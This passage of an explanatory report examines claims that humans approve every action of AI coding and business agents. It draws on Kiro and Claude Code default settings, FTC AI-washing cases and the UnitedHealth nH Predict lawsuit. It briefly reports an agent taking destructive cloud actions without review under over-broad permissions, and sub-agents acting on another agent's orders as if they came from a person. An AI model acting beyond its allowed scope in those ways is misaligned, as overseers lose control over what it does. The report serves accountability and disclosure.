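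A spokesperson also told The Stack, a technology news site, that "by default, Kiro requests authorization before taking any action". The spokesperson added that the engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. (A role is the set of rights under which a person or program acts.) CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* includes the same sentence about the default.

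The spokesperson's phrase "any action" covers more than Kiro's documentation supports. AWS's *Autopilot*, a page last updated on 18 December 2025, describes Autopilot as the default mode, in which Kiro can create files, change code and run commands "without asking for approval at each step". According to AWS's more specific August 2026 documentation, Kiro in Autopilot applies most file changes immediately but asks before running a command unless the user has put that command on a trusted list. By that description, the spokesperson's sentence is true of commands but false of most file edits.

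This doesn't prove Amazon wrong about the outage. Deleting a cloud environment would probably take a command, so the default may well have covered the disputed action. Also, the pages describe Kiro's desktop editor, and the command-line version may behave differently.

But even a perfect description of the default would not establish what happened in December. Amazon does not say whether the engineer saw a prompt, approved one or had switched the prompts off. An employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". A prompt can let a person see an action before it runs, but it would not have corrected the role, which determines how much damage the action can do. In response, Amazon now requires peer review before anyone gets access to live systems, though The Stack pointed out that the company did not specify who counts as a peer.

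Settings can also end up far from the default. Kiro matches trusted commands by their opening characters and does not analyse what follows. A user who trusts everything that starts with "npm", a tool for installing software packages, may also have trusted a second command chained to an npm command.

A claim about a default setting therefore needs to specify which actions the setting covers and who can change it. For Kiro's editor, the claim might read, "When first installed, Kiro asks before running commands. It changes most project files without asking, and you can turn off the prompts for commands." A vendor that knows how many customers have kept the default should add the figure, because if most have changed it, the claim doesn't describe most deployments.

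### How a true claim expires

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* opens with "By default, Claude Code asks users for approval before running commands or modifying files." That was accurate when Anthropic introduced the automated check as an option, but it stopped being accurate for many customers on 14 August 2026, when the check became the default on several plans. On 22 October Anthropic announced that the same default would reach most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week, and promised to email Enterprise administrators before it reached them. Anthropic announced each step, so the older sentence is out of date rather than deceptive.

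Anthropic's security page shows what updating a claim involves. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote there that Claude Code "uses strict read-only permissions by default" and that commands matching no rule needed manual approval. By November, it had put the automated check first and added "In Manual mode" to the descriptions of many protections, including the one about unmatched commands. The protections still exist, but a customer on the new default may not be using them.

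Which description applies depends on the installed version as well as the date. According to Anthropic, the new default requires Claude Code version 2.1.228 or later on Mac and Linux, and 2.1.233 or later on Windows. Two colleagues on the same plan can therefore start work on the same day with different kinds of oversight. The previous default is now called Manual mode, but it still appears as "default" in settings files, so an administrator who sees that word could easily think the new default is in use.

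Advertising rules already distinguish an old statement from one the advertiser is still using. The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) give the example of a building contractor who praises a brand of house paint. If the manufacturer changes the formula, it must ask whether the contractor still holds that view before continuing to use the endorsement. The contractor's old social media post can stay up as long as its date is clear, but the manufacturer must check with the contractor before sharing it again.

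These guides cover endorsements, not a company's descriptions of its own product, but the distinction is sensible here too. A dated blog post about release 4.1 can stay online, but an undated sentence on the home page is a claim about today's product. The vendor makes that claim again whenever a salesperson pastes the sentence into an email.

### When to check again

Four kinds of change should send the vendor back to its route inventory before the claim appears again.

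| Change | How it can break the claim | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| New integration | It adds effects in another company's system, or a second route to an old effect | What the connection can alter, and whether those actions reach the gate |
| New default | It changes what happens for customers who never touched the settings | Which plans, versions and existing customers it affects |
| New scheduled job | It runs when nobody is there to answer | Whether it waits, stops or carries on without an answer |
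| New sub-agent | It takes instructions from a program instead of a person | Whether its actions reach the same gate |

A product can gain integrations that its vendor did not add. Anthropic warns on its security page that a project's settings file does not list every outside tool server Claude Code may load, because plugins can add more.

A scheduled job may need an answer when nobody is there to give one. If the automated check keeps blocking Claude Code during a run that has no screen, Anthropic has the program end the run. Continuing would treat the lack of an answer as consent.

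In the same article, Anthropic describes a subtler problem with sub-agents. A sub-agent receives the main agent's instruction where a user's message would normally be, so everything it does appears to have a person's authority. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over, while it can still be compared with the user's request.

The invented vendor can build these checks into its release process. An engineer who adds a connection or a job has to tell the person responsible for the claim, and the vendor holds the release until that person confirms or changes the wording. The claim also needs an expiry date, perhaps six months away, because customers change their settings and reviewers grow tired even when nothing is released.

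### Do people read the qualifications?

Careful wording achieves little if buyers notice only the headline, and there is experimental evidence that many do. In a study for the FTC, *Effects of a Bristol Windows Advertisement with an “Up To” Savings Claim*, Hastak and Murphy (2012) interviewed 360 homeowners in shopping malls. Each saw one of three versions of a real advertisement. The first promised savings of "up to 47%" on heating and cooling bills, the second left out "up to", and the third kept "up to" but added a box stating that the average owner saves about 25%.

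| | "Up to 47%" | "47%" | "Up to 47%" with the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed all or almost all users would save about 47% | 26.3% | 23.5% | 13.0% |
| Believed at least half would | 43.0% | 45.2% | 42.6% |
| Average estimate of savings | 37.1% | 38.2% | 36.2% |

"Up to" made no significant difference to these beliefs. Hastak told Today that people had probably seen the words, which were in the same type as the rest of the claim, but were too used to them to treat them as a limit. The box halved the share who expected nearly everyone to save 47%. It had no effect on the other two measures, and only about a quarter of the people who saw it mentioned 25% when asked how much the advertisement said they would save.

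This suggests that a vendor shouldn't rely on a footnote to correct "every action", or use "up to 100% of actions approved" instead. All three versions of the advertisement kept 47% in large capitals, and none replaced it with 25%. The experiment is therefore evidence against fixing a broad headline with a qualification elsewhere, but it doesn't test a headline that is narrow from the start. It also involved only one advertisement, for windows, which people looked at briefly in a mall. A finance department choosing payment software may read more closely, or may pass the page to someone who doesn't.

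The invented vendor can check whether its page informs buyers. FTC staff consider the ultimate test of a disclosure to be whether the information reaches people, and they suggest monitoring how many readers click the link to a disclosure. The vendor can also survey likely buyers, and the page fails if most of them can't tell from it that the assistant changes bank details overnight.

### Do careful firms lose sales?

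A competitor that advertises "a human approves every action" for a product with the same sync job will look safer than a vendor that admits to 40%. FTC staff say that clear disclosures benefit advertisers as well as consumers, but offer no data. The careful vendor may well lose some customers, at least among those who compare only headlines.

A vendor can limit the loss by publishing its list of unattended actions and encouraging buyers to ask every supplier for one. It can also advertise what the product does. If the invented vendor's reminders save a finance department two days a month, for example, it can advertise that saving. Anthropic presented its change of default as an improvement in safety and speed, so a company evidently can market an AI product without claiming that a person approves everything, though whether this won or lost Anthropic business is unknown.

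## What happens when a claim fails: regulators, courts and contracts

A vendor that keeps the word "every" in its headline may win customers from a more careful competitor, but it takes a legal risk. Regulators can sue over the claim, as can customers whose contracts repeat it and investors whom the company told the same thing. US authorities have brought many cases over "AI washing", the practice of exaggerating or inventing what a company's AI does. The law firm DLA Piper, in *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), counted thirteen that the FTC filed between 2024 and May 2026. The FTC and other authorities have accused companies of misdescribing what their AI could do, whether AI did the work at all, or how much of it people did.

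### What the AI could do

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a chatbot that it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot matched a human lawyer when it drafted documents or gave advice, and had hired no lawyers to check its work. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

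Evolv Technologies sells AI-powered security scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. The FTC later alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

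A claim about "all weapons", like one about "every action", is false if there is a single exception. The fault in the claim about labour costs is less obvious. A school that used Evolv's figure to compare labour costs would have left out some of the staff the scanners required. When Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting in 2023, it acknowledged that schools might need more staff to run the machines, and it advised them to add conveyor belts and other measures for diverting harmless items by hand.

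Air AI sold business coaching and a conversational AI agent sometimes called Odin. According to DLA Piper's *FTC's latest AI-washing case* (2025), the company claimed that Odin could replace sales staff and "autonomously take actions across 5,000 plus applications". The FTC alleged that Odin often could not place a call, book an appointment or take down an email address, and that customers had to write an answer to every potential question in advance. DLA Piper thought this might be the first consumer protection case over the marketing of AI agents. But the FTC also accused Air AI of false promises about earnings and refunds, so the case was only partly about the software. CFO Dive puts customers' alleged losses at roughly $19 million.

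### Whether AI did the work

Growth Cave sold business opportunities, including help with setting up online courses. It claimed that its "AI software", GrowthBox, would "automate nearly 100% of the process". DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026) reports that the FTC alleged users had to upload their own advertisements, set appointments and write the messages to potential customers. Growth Cave's percentage was a coverage claim about a whole process, though for automation rather than approval, and the FTC disputed it by listing steps that people still did by hand.

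The FTC accused Growth Cave mainly of false promises of income, which it said cost consumers nearly $50 million. The resulting judgments therefore give little idea of what a false claim about automation alone would cost a company.

From 2023, Cox Media Group (CMG) sold small businesses a marketing service called Active Listening. In the complaint *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation*, the FTC alleged that CMG told customers its AI detected relevant conversations through phones, televisions and smart speakers, so that a plumber, for example, could advertise to people who had just mentioned needing one. According to the FTC, the service used no voice data, and CMG instead bought lists of email addresses from data brokers and resold them at a large markup. The FTC also alleged that CMG advertised territories as small as a ten-mile radius, although the lists contained people from across the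 country.

CMG also told its customers that consumers had "opted in" by accepting terms of service when they installed an app or set up a device. The FTC responded that clicking through mandatory terms is not opt-in consent to such an invasive service. The FTC's point is about privacy, but the invented vendor would be making a similar argument if it counted the refund rule as approval of each refund. The vendor's argument would be better than CMG's, because the finance manager chose the rule freely and knew what it was for.

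Selling Active Listening to businesses rather than consumers did not protect CMG. By DLA Piper's count, seven of the FTC's last eight AI-washing cases involved claims made to businesses. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) concludes that the same standards of deception and evidence apply whether the buyer is a consumer or a sophisticated company.

The FTC also charged MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, two smaller firms that had supplied CMG with marketing materials, sales pitches and answers to customers' questions. It alleged that they had given CMG the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive. A company that makes approval screens for other vendors could face the same charge if it also supplied them with a deceptive claim, such as a brochure line saying "a human approves every action" for products whose schedulers and sync jobs it had never examined.

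### Hidden human labour

Some companies have exaggerated in the opposite direction, claiming that software did work that people were doing. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, describes one such company in *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025).

Presto sold a voice-ordering system to drive-through restaurants. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, it claimed that the system eliminated human order taking. In the original version of Presto's own technology, software turned a customer's speech into text, and a worker, often in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered the order. Every order needed such a worker. A more advanced version, which Presto began to pilot in June 2023, still needed one for about 70% of orders.

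Presto also told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95%. The figure counted only interventions by restaurant staff. Suppose a restaurant takes 1,000 orders, its staff step in on 50, and off-site workers enter all 1,000. The rate is 95% by Presto's definition but zero by the ordinary definition, which counts any human intervention. An analyst who covered the company's shares had assumed the ordinary definition.

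The Presto case is the closest match in the enforcement record to the invented vendor's claim. Presto measured what happened at one location and reported the result under a name that readers took to describe the whole system, just as the vendor reports what happens on its approval screen. Some of Presto's executives objected, including one who complained in January 2023 that the company was advertising its accuracy "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work".

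The SEC also found that nobody at Presto was formally responsible for the accuracy of its filings. Naming an owner for each claim is meant to prevent this. One of the provisions the SEC applied requires only negligence, so a company can violate it without intending to mislead anyone. Presto agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings, which do not bind anyone else.

Prosecutors have brought criminal charges against Albert Saniger, who founded the shopping app Nate. The US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (2025) that a grand jury had indicted him for securities fraud and wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. According to the indictment, Saniger told investors that Nate's AI completed online purchases without people, except in certain "edge cases", while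 the true automation rate was effectively zero. It also alleges that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines made the purchases by hand, and that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard that showed the rate. The SEC filed a parallel civil suit and alleged in *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) that he raised over $42 million. Saniger is presumed innocent unless prosecutors prove the charges.

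The other six cases ended in settlements. The CMG orders became final in August 2026 and last 20 years, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026).

| Company | Who acted | Standing of the facts | Main terms | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | FTC | Alleged | Needs evidence before comparing its service with a real lawyer; must notify people who subscribed in 2021–2023 | $193,000 |
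| Evolv | FTC | Alleged | No false claims about detection, testing, labour costs or AI; some schools may cancel their contracts | None announced |
| Air AI | FTC | Alleged | May not sell business opportunities | $18 million judgment, of which the operators pay $50,000 |
| Growth Cave | FTC | Alleged | May not sell business opportunities or credit repair; no misleading claims about AI | $48.6 million judgments, partly suspended; its two chief executives must sell assets, including a house and a Ferrari |
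| CMG and two partners | FTC | Alleged | No false claims about features, voice data, consent or location | $930,000, of which CMG pays $880,000 |
| Presto | SEC | Found, with Presto's consent to the order | Must not break the same rules again | None |

### A promise that clinicians decide

In November 2023, patients and the estates of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, over a sentence that resembles a human-approval claim. The patients had bought its Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to the federal health insurance scheme for older people. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), UnitedHealth promised in the plan documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions on the health care services you receive".

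The plaintiffs asked UnitedHealth to cover care after a serious illness or injury, and it refused. They allege that a program called nH Predict made these decisions in place of doctors. The program compares a patient with similar patients and estimates how much care the patient will need. The plaintiffs allege that employees had to follow its estimates or risk losing their jobs, and that patients who appealed denials won more than 90% of the time.

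UnitedHealth disputes this. In 2024, according to the court, it denied any use of nH Predict. It later argued more narrowly that it had not used the program before July 2019, and that the plaintiffs were wrong to assume the program made coverage decisions.

Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal Medicare law displaced five of the plaintiffs' seven claims, including those for unfair and deceptive insurance practices. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to go ahead because he could resolve them by comparing the company's conduct with its own documents. Without the sentence about clinical staff and physicians, the plaintiffs might have had no case left.

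The UnitedHealth ruling allowed the plaintiffs to sue but did not decide whether their account was true. The same goes for the ruling against Cigna, whose lawyers had argued that a medical director decided each claim by pressing the button. Cigna's doctors did sign the denials, so a court in that case must examine how much they reviewed. In the UnitedHealth case, a court must examine whether the software decided anything, which the parties still dispute.

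UnitedHealth wanted to settle that question first, for the named patients only, before handing over wider evidence. The court refused, and its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required the company to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what the company hoped to gain from it, and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth also had to hand over records about the pay incentives and discipline of the employees who recommend care, and about the work and membership of its internal AI Review Board.

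A vendor that makes an oversight claim should expect similar requests. The invented vendor could not limit the evidence to its approval screen if a court considered the sync job relevant to the promise. But the court in the UnitedHealth case excluded the program's source code and data, as well as policies for two types of facility where UnitedHealth had given evidence that it did not use nH Predict. The plaintiffs had offered nothing to contradict that evidence. A vendor could use a dated inventory of its routes in the same way, to show that some parts of its business have no bearing on the claim.

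The case remains undecided. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the court gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence supporting a class action. Its earlier *Scheduling Order* (2025) allows work on expert evidence for trial until April 2027.

Texas's September 2024 settlement with Pieces Technologies is sometimes mentioned alongside such cases. Pieces, whose AI summarises hospital patients' records, had advertised fewer than one severe "hallucination", or invented statement, per 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that this rate was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. The dispute concerned the accuracy of the summaries, so it offers little guidance on claims about who checks them.

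### What a case over human approval would have to prove

None of these cases decides whether a company may advertise human approval that exists in only one module. Presto's claim was about the absence of people, and the UnitedHealth plaintiffs allege that software replaced clinicians, not that some decisions bypassed them. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), a lawyer's review of FTC actions, includes no such case either. Existing law still allows a reasonable estimate of what each kind of plaintiff would need.

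The FTC would have to prove that a significant minority of reasonable buyers take "a human approves every action" to cover reminders, record changes, retries and refunds as well as payments. It would also have to show that the assistant does some of these things without anyone's approval, which it could do with a month of records from the bank, the mail server and the accounting software. Materiality should be easy to prove because the claim is express.

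The FTC could also argue that the vendor lacked adequate evidence when it published the claim, as it did over DoNotPay's untested AI lawyer and Workado's borrowed accuracy figure. A vendor that had checked only its approval log would have trouble rebutting this. This theory requires less proof because the FTC can rely on gaps in the vendor's files instead of tracing every route through the system.

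The vendor's best defence would be that its claim covered only part of the product. It could support this narrow reading with a "Payments" heading above the sentence, a list of automatic functions given to each buyer, or a survey of buyers. None of these would help much with a sync job that the vendor wrote, switched on and left out of its manual.

A customer suing for breach of contract would need to prove more, namely that the vendor promised human approval in the contract, that it broke the promise and that the breach caused the loss. Suppose the sync job replaced a supplier's bank details with a thief's, and the customer then paid the thief $60,000. The vendor will argue that the bookkeeper approved the payment herself. The customer will answer that she approved a payment to the supplier and that nobody approved the change of account.

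The customer may lose because of the contract's terms before anyone considers that argument. Software contracts often provide that the written agreement replaces whatever the vendor said earlier, and many cap damages at about a year's fees. If "every action" appears only on the web page, the customer may have to rely on the law of misrepresentation, which varies from state to state. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs avoided this problem because the promise was in their plan documents.

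Those plaintiffs also argue, in *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, that one measure of damages is what members overpaid for plans that did not deliver what the company promised. This measure does not require tracing each bad decision. Suppose 500 customers each pay the invented vendor $1,000 a month, and would have paid only $900 if they had known about the unattended actions. Together they overpaid by $600,000 in a year, even if a thief robbed only one of them. Proving the $900 figure would be difficult. UnitedHealth has sought to add a "filed-rate" defence, under which courts may not second-guess prices that a company has filed with a regulator. A software vendor would not normally have that defence.

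### The direction of policy

Federal policy has moved away from restricting AI tools and towards policing what companies say about them. Under the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the FTC was to review its past orders and set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December 2025 it set aside an order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. The order had barred Rytr from offering a service that generates customer reviews, because users might post fake ones. The FTC concluded that its complaint had not described a violation of the law. The complaint did not allege that Rytr created deceptive marketing, that the tool was inherently deceptive, or that the company had reason to know users would break the law.

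The reasoning in the Rytr decision gives vendors little basis to expect more leniency from the FTC about oversight claims, because Rytr faced liability for what its customers might write, while the invented vendor wrote its own sentence. DiResta describes the FTC as now making fewer attempts to restrict the technology while continuing to act against false or unsupported statements. The FTC brought the CMG case five months after the Rytr decision. In Senate testimony in April 2026, Chairman Andrew Ferguson presented such cases as helping the AI market grow "by targeting bad actors who undermine innovation through deception". The agency may bring fewer of them than it would like, because only two of its five commissioner seats were filled in August.

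On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement about AI companies that steer their systems' outputs towards undisclosed objectives. The proposal treats this as potential deception, because users expect a system to aim for accurate answers. A wrong answer would not be a violation by itself. A company could avoid deceiving users by disclosing its objectives clearly and conspicuously enough to change what they expect, but not by putting the disclosure in the terms of service. The statement was still a proposal when DiResta described it on 19 August. Even if finalized, it would cover a model's outputs, not who approves its actions. The same approach to disclosure would apply to a vendor's list of unattended functions.

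California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful AI models. It bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, which makes it more forgiving than the FTC's test. It would not apply to the invented assistant, but it could apply to a frontier developer that claimed people review every high-risk action its models take inside the company when software approved some of them.

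### Who can use which remedy

These laws protect different people, and a buyer can bring only some of the cases itself.

| Remedy | Who can seek it | What it can achieve | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order under the FTC Act | The FTC | Stops the claim; may require evidence, notices to customers, cancellation rights or refunds | Buyers can complain to the FTC but cannot sue under the Act |
| Contract damages | Customers | Pay for a loss or an overpayment | The promise usually has to be in the contract, which may cap the sum |
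| False advertising suit | Competitors | Stops the claim; may recover lost profits | Courts usually want outside evidence of what an implied claim conveys |
| Industry review | Often competitors | A public recommendation to change the claim | No legal force |
| Securities action | The SEC or investors | Orders, penalties or compensation for investors | The statement must have mattered to investors |
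| Criminal charges | Prosecutors | Prison or fines | Prosecutors must prove intent beyond reasonable doubt |

The National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's own reviewer, cannot compel a company to do anything, but Fleischaker notes that regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers cite its decisions. It may therefore be useful to the careful vendor that publishes its 40% coverage and loses sales to a competitor whose advertising says "every". Fleischaker also reports that in 2026 investors filed several class actions over AI washing.

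How the FTC can get refunds depends on which law a company broke. If the company broke FTC rules such as those on telemarketing and business opportunities, the agency can ask a federal court for money directly. It accused Air AI of breaking those rules as well as the FTC Act. The CMG complaint relied on the Act alone, so without a settlement the FTC would have had to win an order in its own administrative proceeding and then file a second case in federal court, according to DLA Piper. A complaint about bill-payment software would probably also rely on the Act alone, so a vendor that refused to settle could delay refunds for years.

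Customers may recover little even when a judgment is large. If Air AI's customers did lose $19 million, the $50,000 that its operators must pay comes to about 26 cents for every $100 lost. The right to cancel, which Evolv's settlement gave some schools, may be worth more than a share of a small fund, particularly to a customer whose contract runs for several years. A buyer can also negotiate that right in advance by making the list of approved actions part of the contract and any false entry on the list grounds for cancelling.

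The supplier whose $60,000 went to the thief has no contract with the vendor, so it will usually turn to the customer, which generally still owes the bill. The customer then has to pay twice or recover the money from the vendor, and its chances of recovery may depend on whether anyone copied the promise from the web page into their contract.
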